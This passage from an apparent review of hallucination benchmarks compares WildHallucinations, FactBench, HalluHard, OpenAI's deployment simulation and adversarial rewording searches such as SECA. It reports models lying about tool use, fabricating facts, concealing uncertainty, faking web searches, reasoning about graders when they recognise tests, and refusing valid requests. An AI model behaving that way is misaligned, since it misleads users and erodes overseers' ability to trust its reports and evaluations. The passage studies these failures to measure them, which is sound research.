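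*WildHallucinations*, by Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), takes names from WildChat but doesn't use the questions people asked there. Language models extracted proper nouns from non-toxic English messages and discarded any with more than one meaning. The researchers then searched Google for each name and dropped those that returned no usable web page. About 7,900 names remained, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among their sources. The researchers asked 15 models the same question about each name: "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?"

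Most of these steps make the task easier. A model can't confuse two people who share a name if the test contains no shared names. Dropping names without web pages probably lowers the hallucination rate, because they include the most obscure subjects and any that users made up. The fixed question removes users' false premises and lets a model choose which facts to mention. A model asked when a small driving school opened needs the year, but it can leave the year out of a general description.

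Counting each name once has the opposite effect because, as with PopQA, it gives a rate per subject rather than per query. Nigeria therefore has the same weight as the Jeyam Driving School. Some names may also come from requests, such as editing a letter, in which the user did not want a description.

A program split each answer into single claims and checked them against the web pages. The pages did not support 7.7% of the claims from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11.2% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24.9% of those from the small open model Mistral 7B. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest rate, 6.6%, but it declined to describe 27% of the subjects. Among the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models described, Haiku's rate was 6.3% and GPT-4o's was 4.9%.

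On the same 5,891 subjects, 60% of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one unsupported fact. The answers averaged about 27 facts each. If errors were independent and each fact had a 4.9% chance of being wrong, 74% of answers would contain at least one error, so the errors must cluster somewhat. The low rate per fact also depends on how the program splits sentences into facts, because some of the extracted facts are trivial, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university.

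The checker made mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the claims it had marked as unsupported for 50 subjects and found that 19% of those from GPT-4o weren't real errors. Correcting for this would lower GPT-4o's rate from 7.7% to about 6.2%, but the researchers didn't check how many false claims the checker had accepted.

Models hallucinated more on subjects without Wikipedia pages, even when they could search the web. Search generally helped only a little, and one model, Sonar-Large, hallucinated less without it.

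### FactBench: from half a million prompts to a thousand

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept users' prompts as written but filtered them more heavily, starting with the first message of each English conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The last column of the table gives each effect's probable direction, which the researchers didn't measure.

| Step | Prompts left | What it removes | Probable effect on the rate |
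|---|---|---|---|
| keep prompts of 32 characters or more | 516,771 | short questions | up |
| remove redacted and duplicate prompts | 294,333 | questions about people, repeats of common questions | mixed |
| remove prompts that fit no topic | about 151,600 | niche requests | down |
| keep prompts with checkable answers | about 70,000 | stories, translations, puzzles | up |
| keep "useful" prompts | about 4,200 | vague requests, requests for live data | down |
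| keep the highest hallucination scores | 1,000 | prompts that models had answered well | up |

At 30 characters, "What is the capital of France?" is too short to qualify. Removing duplicates also means that a question thousands of people ask counts once. Usefulness includes clarity and appeal to a wide audience, which again excludes many niche requests. Only the last step selects prompts because models failed them.

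For that step, the researchers graded the answers already in the log and gave each a hallucination score:

H = (U + 0.5 · D) / √V

V is the number of checkable claims in the answer, U the number that the evidence didn't support and D the number that the grader couldn't decide. Dividing by the square root of V instead of V gives long answers higher scores. An answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 16 scores 0.5, while one with 8 out of 64 scores 1, although an eighth of the claims are unsupported in both. The filter is therefore more likely to select prompts that lead to long answers, as well as prompts that lead to errors.

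Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sorted the prompts into three tiers by the strength of the model that had answered them in the log. A prompt is "hard" if one of the stronger models, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, gave the poor answer, and "easy" if a weaker model such as Vicuna 13B did. Strong models often succeed where weak ones fail, so the tiers are a reasonable guide to difficulty. However, an easy-tier prompt could be difficult for every model, because the log usually shows only one weak model's answer to it.

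The next table shows the share of GPT-4o's claims that were not supported, according to four grading methods. The researchers' own is called VERIFY.

| Grading method | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 43% | 41% | 27% |
| SAFE | 33% | 30% | 21% |
| VERIFY | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The grading method changes the result more than the tier does. FActScore searches for evidence only in Wikipedia, which doesn't cover many of the subjects in these conversations. Factcheck-GPT uses a language model's own knowledge when it finds no evidence, so it accepts more claims. VERIFY's figures include undecided claims, and when annotators examined a sample of GPT-4o's undecided claims, 68% were true. The 24% therefore overestimates the share of false claims.

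The mix of tiers also affects the measured rate. Of the roughly 242,000 prompts counted by model, 6% had gone to strong models and 81% to weak ones. In the finished test, those shares are 53% and 14%. GPT-4o's overall rate by VERIFY is 20.5% with the test's mix. Weighting the tiers by their share of the log would lower it to about 11%, though that figure would still cover only prompts that passed all the filters.

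The rate leaves out refusals, so models that decline to answer avoid these errors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused close to 10% of the hard prompts, and a quarter of its refusals had no valid reason. For example, it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice.

FactBench is due to get new prompts every year, which should keep it difficult for newer models without making it more representative.

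### Facts in conversations that aren't about facts

FactBench keeps only prompts with checkable answers, but requests for creative writing or editing can also produce false claims. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots make factual claims, true or false. They took English conversations from WildChat, removed the 20% about maths or coding and drew a random sample of 3,000 from the rest.

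They used two programs to extract factual claims. One found claims in 45.1% of conversations, the other in 79.0%. People then read 100 claims from each and judged whether they were "check-worthy", meaning that someone should verify them against an outside source. "Water is wet" is a factual claim but doesn't need checking. The annotators judged 40% and 64% of the claims check-worthy, which gives the conservative estimates:

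0.451 × 0.40 = 18% and 0.790 × 0.64 = 51%

These figures are low because they were calculated as if each conversation contained only one claim, when the average was 10 with one program and 30 with the other. When Joko and colleagues used automatic classifiers to judge every claim, the share of conversations with at least one check-worthy claim rose to between 32% and 76%. All of these figures indicate how many conversations give a model the opportunity to hallucinate. They aren't hallucination rates, because Joko and colleagues didn't test whether the claims were true.

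Many of those opportunities arise when the user isn't asking for information. The researchers classified only 33.5% of user messages as requests for information, but 41% to 58% of the responses to creative-writing requests contained a check-worthy claim. One user asked how English knights and samurai would realistically have treated each other in the 14th century, and ChatGPT described a code called Bushido as if it had existed then. Another asked for a fake lawsuit and got one that cited a nonexistent law. Whether that law is a hallucination depends on whether the user understood that it was part of the fiction.

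Removing some kinds of prompts can raise or lower the rate. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 prompts. It makes a false claim in 12% of its responses to the 300 requests for information, 2% of its responses to the 500 writing and editing requests, and 8% of its responses to the 200 coding requests, for example by describing a function that doesn't exist.

| Prompts included | Responses with a false claim | Rate |
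|---|---|---|
| all | 62 of 1,000 | 6.2% |
| all except coding | 46 of 800 | 5.8% |
| requests for information only | 36 of 300 | 12% |

The 6.2% is the chance that any given response contains a false claim, and the 12% is the chance that a response to a factual question does. A company that reports 6.2% and a researcher who reports 12% could both be right about the same chatbot.

Converting between them requires knowing what share of prompts ask for information, and that share depends on the classifier. In the original WildChat analysis, a different classifier put 6.3% of first messages in English conversations under "factual info" and 61.9% under assisted or creative writing. Joko and colleagues had removed coding and maths, which raises the share of everything else, but that explains only a small part of the gap between 6.3% and 33.5%. Most of the gap must come from how the two classifiers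 define their categories.

### HalluHard: realistic conversations that no user had

Unlike the three tests from 2024, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) doesn't take its questions from chat logs. Fan, Delsad and colleagues wanted conversations with several turns and open-ended answers, as in real use, but on subjects where models often fail. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Many of the legal questions came from an earlier study, and a language model wrote the questions about papers and guidelines. Half of the papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

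| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking had error rates of 4.5% to 4.8% on ChatGPT-like prompts with search, but a hallucination rate of 65% on HalluHard without search. The subjects, the lack of search and the definition of hallucination each account for part of this difference. Fan and colleagues tell the model to cite a source for every factual claim, and they count a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. On research questions without search, 39% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, while 84% had content that the cited source didn't support. Most users don't ask for a citation after every claim, so they would see fewer failures of this kind.

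The overall rate also averages two different measures. The rate is a share of claims for law, research and medicine, but a share of responses for coding. With search, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 86% to 29% on medical questions but rose slightly on coding questions, from 26% to 29%.

HalluHard's simulated conversations show how hallucination changes from one answer to the next, which single questions can't. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. Hallucination rates rose during conversations that required citations but fell in coding conversations, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower, such as a request to fix one function. The rate in a long conversation therefore depends partly on the follow-up questions, which a language model chooses in HalluHard.

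## OpenAI's deployment simulation: predicting the rate in real use

A developer can test a new model on recent private conversations, which outside researchers don't have. Before the release, these conversations contain only the old model's answers, so OpenAI replays them and has the new model answer in place of the old one. It calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare forecasts made this way with the models' behavior after release.

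The study covers misbehaviour from sexual content to lying about tools, but doesn't report a hallucination rate. It's still useful here because the researchers predicted how often misbehaviour would occur in real use and then checked, which nobody can do with a SimpleQA score alone.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
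2. Let the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model grade the replies. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

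If x is the beginning of a conversation and h(x) the new model's chance of misbehaving in its next reply, then

forecast = Σₓ P_old(x) · h(x)

actual rate = Σₓ P_new(x) · h(x)

P_old is the traffic of the current model, and P_new is the traffic of its successor. The forecast is exact if the traffic stays the same and the simulation reproduces h(x) faithfully.

The beginning of a conversation can include the old model's replies, so the new model may build on a mistake it wouldn't have made itself. The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

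### The forecasts and their timing

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their Thinking versions. The researchers tracked 20 categories, of which eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine are kinds of deception or evasion. When judging those nine, the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, could also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

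The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's blog post on the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls these final forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision.

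The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which were common would also get a high correlation. Comparing simulation with simpler methods is a more demanding test.

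### Compared with prompts that earlier models failed

OpenAI's system cards report how often models produce disallowed content on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts are selected adversarially, like SimpleQA's questions, but were written by users.

The resulting rates are far higher than those in real use. GPT-5 produced disallowed harassment on 24.1% of the challenging prompts but in 32 of every 100,000 real replies, a ratio of about 750 to 1. For help with violent wrongdoing, the rates were 1.8% and 35 in 100,000, a ratio of about 50 to 1. As with SimpleQA, no single factor would convert the rate on challenging prompts into the rate in real use.

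Challenging prompts could still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. The researchers checked this for nine categories of disallowed content across three releases.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

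The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports in its key points that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time, but omits there that this figure covers only cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. Over all 27 cases the simulation was right 74% of the time, and for small changes neither method did much better than chance. For large changes across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

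Three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed were in extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts in these comparisons, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage than when extremism is included. But the extremism cases should still count, because it is a real weakness of challenging prompts that they can stop producing failures.

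Challenging prompts can also wrongly predict whether a new model will fail more or less often in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 in 100,000 real replies, while the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

To forecast real rates from the challenging-prompt results, the researchers fitted a line for each category, on a logarithmic scale, to the results of the three earlier models, which are very few points for such a fit. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation's forecast was closer in six of the nine categories. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat the result as confirmatory because they corrected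 an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Compared with assuming no change

An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9.

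The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

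A forecast of no change also can't reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their automated search would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how often the search would miss something.

### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

Two of the 20 categories come closest to hallucination. A reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates that it isn't. It counts as concealed uncertainty if the model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete.

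Both categories leave out the most ordinary kind of hallucination, an honest mistake. Suppose a model says a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1936. If the model's reasoning shows it made the year up, the reply is a fabricated fact. If the model "believed" 1932 was right, the reply belongs in neither category, although the user gets the same wrong year.

For GPT-5.2, the two categories together cover at most 0.51% of replies. Aigazine reported that OpenAI's own hallucination test, which used prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, found major errors in 5.8% of the same model's responses, about 11 times that share. The samples and graders differ, but most false statements evidently fall outside the two categories, so their rates don't measure how often the model hallucinates overall.

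The simulation predicted the rates of fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty less accurately than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have. It forecast a far lower rate of fabricated facts than GPT-5.2's, but the real rate rose by 20%, to more than twice the forecast. With about 200,000 conversations, chance would typically move a rate of this size by only about 12% in either direction. For concealed uncertainty, the forecast was 37% too high, while the real rate hardly changed.

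Fabricated facts were also the reason the simulation scored worse overall than assuming no change. The researchers scored forecasts by how probable they made the observed counts, so forecast errors in common categories weigh most, and fabricated facts were the most common category. Over the other 19 categories combined, the simulation scored slightly better than assuming no change. But removing the worst category after seeing the results wouldn't be a fair test, and if lying about tools were removed instead, the simulation would lose by a much wider margin.

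When the researchers registered their forecasts, they miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it weakened their own method's result. The simulation's advantage hadn't been statistically significant even before the correction.

Later system cards give further reasons for caution. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast a rise in fabricated facts but suspected that some of it was false positives caused by removing personal details from the conversations. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes the grader for this category as having lower precision, so a larger share of the replies it marks are false alarms. In the same card, OpenAI predicts a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty with GPT-5.6 Sol. It used a significance level of 0.1 without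 correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

The method could forecast an ordinary hallucination rate if the grader checked facts instead of looking for deception. It would also need far fewer conversations. At a rate of 5%, grading 2,000 replies gives a 95% margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Checking the claims in each reply would take the most work.

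### Changed traffic or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. This gives three rates:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations
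- S, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own conversations
- A, the actual rate in GPT-5.4's traffic

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

F / A = (F / S) · (S / A)

F and S use the same model and simulation, so F/S measures the effect of the change in traffic. S and A use the same traffic, so S/A measures how unfaithful the simulation is. The two errors can partly cancel. If the change in traffic makes a forecast 1.5 times too low and the simulation makes it 2 times too high, the result is 1.33 times too high.

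Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the 21-fold error on calculator hacking must include at least an 8-fold error from the simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed.

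Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search may return different pages a month later, and an unreleased model shouldn't be free to change real files. For coding tasks, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. A model asked to tell real work from simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it could consult the original conversation, the code and past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, so the company still uses the method.

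Changed traffic had a reassuringly small effect, but only successive models in one series were compared. A model with a major new ability might attract very different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would remain accurate in that case. Rates also changed while the same model was in use, often by more than they differed between successive models, so a typical-user rate should be reported with a date as well as a model name. Updates to the product's instructions may explain some of these changes.

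### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's traffic, so the team tested whether WildChat, a public log of conversations with a free chatbot, could replace it. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates in real use. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. Using the WildChat forecasts, the team correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

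That is a good result for conversations from 2023 and 2024. It shows that a random sample of real prompts can give roughly the right rate for many behaviours, even when the sample is old and comes from a different group of users. The result doesn't validate heavily filtered tests such as HaluEval-Wild or FactBench.

A companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extends the check to five models and 19 categories. Its results are less favourable for hallucination. Sheahan and Carroll consider six of the categories most relevant to agentic use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. These six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger in this group than in the other categories.

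The factor of 37 is hard to interpret because it must be on a different scale from the post's average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A perfect forecast has an error factor of 1, so errors 37 times larger in six of the eight categories would raise the average to at least 28. WildChat clearly predicts this group less well, but the post doesn't give separate errors for fabricated facts or concealed uncertainty, so either could be predicted much better or worse than the group as a whole.

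Outsiders also can't see a commercial model's full chain of thought, which is needed to apply the definition of a fabricated fact. Without the chain of thought, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An ordinary hallucination test wouldn't have this problem, because a fact-checker needs only the answer.

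### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or evading oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

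This is surprising because the prompts have so little in common. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as hallucination and poor handling of uncertainty, in which case both methods measure general quality and provide little information about rare, serious misbehaviour.

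The models' ages could also explain much of the agreement. Newer models tended to score better on both measures, so the rankings would be similar even if the measures had nothing else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. The judge may also favour other OpenAI models, as the post acknowledges. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

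Even if the rankings matched perfectly, the rates could differ. If every model misbehaved 100 times as often in Petri's conversations as in ordinary ones, the rankings would still be identical.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it does with users. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because the prompts contain few signs of a test.

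To check this, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. They also searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody might be monitoring or grading the model.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.9% | 0.8% |
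| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| tests for scheming | almost 100% | 62% |
| tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

The model identified simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones, but it recognised almost every conventional test. A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it answers. Such thinking, called metagaming, was rare in the two question-and-answer tests, though still several times as common as in real use.

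Evaluation awareness could raise or lower a model's measured hallucination rate. Recognising a test can't supply facts the model hasn't learned, but it could make the model guess more if it predicts that right answers earn points, or abstain more if it predicts a trap. The study didn't measure either change, so it can't show how much evaluation awareness affects a SimpleQA score.

### What the private data leaves out

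The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, the API, and any conversation with an attached file. If a lawyer uploaded a contract and the model invented a clause in its summary, that error would not appear in the data. The check after release used the same exclusions, so a close match between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the forecast holds for the excluded conversations.

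The same is true of the grader, which graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half the fabricated facts in both, the forecast can still match the outcome perfectly. A good match shows that OpenAI can predict the rate its grader will measure, but only a check of the grader itself can show whether that rate is correct.

Outsiders can't run that check or repeat the study, because the conversations are private and OpenAI publishes only aggregate rates. The public registration fixed the hypotheses and scoring rules in advance and made the later corrections visible, but outsiders can't use it to confirm the production rates, which OpenAI's researchers also needed to validate WildChat. No one knows whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models. It may suit OpenAI's models better, because its users were talking to them.

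OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcome because it had changed the simulation too much. It promises to make that comparison possible in future cards. On GPT-5.5's own traffic, the revised simulation was off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure how faithful the simulation is, not how well it predicts the behavior of a model nobody has used yet.

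## Searching for the prompts that fail: worst-case rates and rare errors

A random sample of conversations, like the one OpenAI replays, contains few of the prompts on which a model is most likely to fail. Evaluators who want those prompts have to search for them. They often describe what they find as the worst case, but people use that term for three different quantities:

- the error rate on a set of hard questions, such as SimpleQA
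- the success rate of a search that may try many prompts for each question
- the highest failure probability among the prompts that users will actually send

Suppose users send a chatbot a million different prompts. The chatbot has a 1% chance of hallucinating on 990,000 of them, a 30% chance on 9,999 harder ones and a 90% chance on the last one. The typical-user rate, averaged over all the prompts, is about 1.3%, while a test made up of the 10,000 hardest prompts gives 30%. If a search samples ten independent responses to each hard prompt, it finds at least one hallucination on 97% of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The highest failure probability on any single prompt is 90%.

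All of these figures describe the same model. The 97% also depends on how many tries the evaluator makes. It would be 30% with one try and almost 100% with twenty.

### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of producing a failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of hallucinating each time it answers a question, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63.4% for a hundred. An evaluator who tries each question a hundred times could therefore report making the model hallucinate on 63% of questions, even though it answers each one correctly 99% of the time.

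Real questions don't all have the same p. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on solving problems through repeated attempts, averages the formula over problems of different difficulty, and the same arithmetic works for wrong answers. The three sets of questions in the table all have a 1% failure rate on the first attempt.

| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
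|---|---|---|---|
| every question fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| a tenth of the questions fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1% of the questions always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Reporting failure rates for both one attempt and many therefore shows whether a model occasionally fails on every question or always fails on a few. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) covers an intermediate case, in which many questions have a per-attempt probability p close to zero. The share of questions with no successes (or, here, no failures) then shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase in attempts, much more slowly than the formula for one question predicts.

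Repeated sampling can also change how models compare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When the models chose the most likely word at each step, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

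### SECA: the same question in other words

A search can also change the prompt between attempts. Earlier methods often inserted gibberish, told the model to answer falsely or changed what the question asked, so their results were weak evidence about ordinary use. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for natural rewordings that keep a question's meaning but produce a wrong answer. In one example, a model correctly answered 12 when asked for the value of p in 24 = 2p, but answered 8 when asked what p is if doubling it results in 24.

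The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Liang and colleagues kept 347 questions for which all seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability, which is roughly the opposite of SimpleQA's rule. One language model proposed rewordings, and the search favoured those that made a chosen wrong option more likely. A stronger model checked that each rewording and its original implied each other and had the same correct answer, and that the rewording added no information and omitted nothing essential.

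The search counted as successful if the target model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question. The researchers report results for one answer and for 30 answers, with and without rewording. The table gives the plain average over 16 subjects for four of the seven models.

| Model | Original, 1 answer | Original, 30 answers | Reworded, 1 answer | Reworded, 30 answers |
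|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.6% | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 28% |

Asking the original question 30 times raised Llama's rate more than rewording it did, while for GPT-4o mini rewording had a much larger effect than repetition. If GPT-4o mini had an 18% chance of failing each time it answered any reworded question, it would have failed over 99% of them at least once in 30 answers. It failed only 28%, so its errors must be concentrated in about a quarter of the questions. It got those wrong roughly two thirds of the time, so the search had found repeatable errors, not just unlucky answers.

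Some of the rewordings may have changed the question. Two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions. One judged that 23% of the rewordings it had accepted weren't equivalent to the original, and the other judged that 32% weren't. Liang and colleagues report almost no changes of meaning in their final prompts, but they measured this with the same checker. The search may also favour faulty rewordings, because a model's answer is more likely to be marked wrong if the question has changed.

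Even the valid rewordings aren't typical of what people write. Successful prompts tended to be longer than the originals and use more varied vocabulary. One candidate rewording of a question about the wild ancestor of maize referred to "ancient vegetation" and a "progenitor of contemporary maize".

The study also does not compare its results with those from randomly chosen rewordings. The search could consider up to 270 rewordings of each question, and the 18% for GPT-4o mini comes from the most damaging one it found. Someone who phrases the question in their own words would probably get a wrong answer far less often. The target models were also small or old by current standards, and none reasoned before answering.

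### Searches through documents and subjects

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapts SECA and four other search methods to questions about a supplied document. The methods reword only the question, not the document. The adapted SECA produced unfaithful answers to 70% of the FaithEval questions that GPT-5 mini had originally answered faithfully, and to 24% of those in ANAH-v2. For GPT-5 chat, the rates were 57% on FaithEval and 10% on ANAH-v2.

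The choice of questions matters even when the evaluator uses the same search method. FaithEval's documents deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model has to choose between the text and what it learned in training. ANAH-v2 has shorter documents and easier questions.

These success rates also include failures that aren't hallucinations. In the tests that used only the models' answers to guide the search, a classifier labelled 23% of the failures SECA found as refusals, hedges or claims of insufficient information. It found unsupported or invented content in only 11%, and faulty reasoning in 29%.

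*Dive into Ambiguity* (2026) presents another automated search for rewordings that cause factual errors, and evaluates its success against the computation it uses. Every such study should report the amount of computation, because a 50% success rate after ten attempts means something different from 50% after a thousand.

A search can also vary the subject of the questions instead of their wording. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched Wikipedia for paragraphs about which a model gives wrong answers. Their method starts with 40 paragraphs from a range of categories and has GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about them. It then moves to paragraphs similar to those that led to the most errors, and continues until the budget runs out.

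The error rate rose as the search went on, so the final rate depends partly on when the evaluator stops. DeepSeek-V3 answered 42% of the questions from this search wrongly, compared with 26% of an equal number from an earlier automated method. Faulty reference answers are unlikely to explain the high error rate, because students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found every reference answer correct. This search also asks each question in several wordings, which reduces the effect of any single wording.

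### Forecasting the worst prompt users will send

None of these searches estimates the highest failure probability among the prompts users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do this by extrapolating from a much smaller test. They first estimate each test query's failure probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular bad answer. They then convert each p into a score:

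ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the ten queries with the highest scores, they fit a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n and converting back to a probability gives

Q(n) = exp(−C · n⁻ᵏ)

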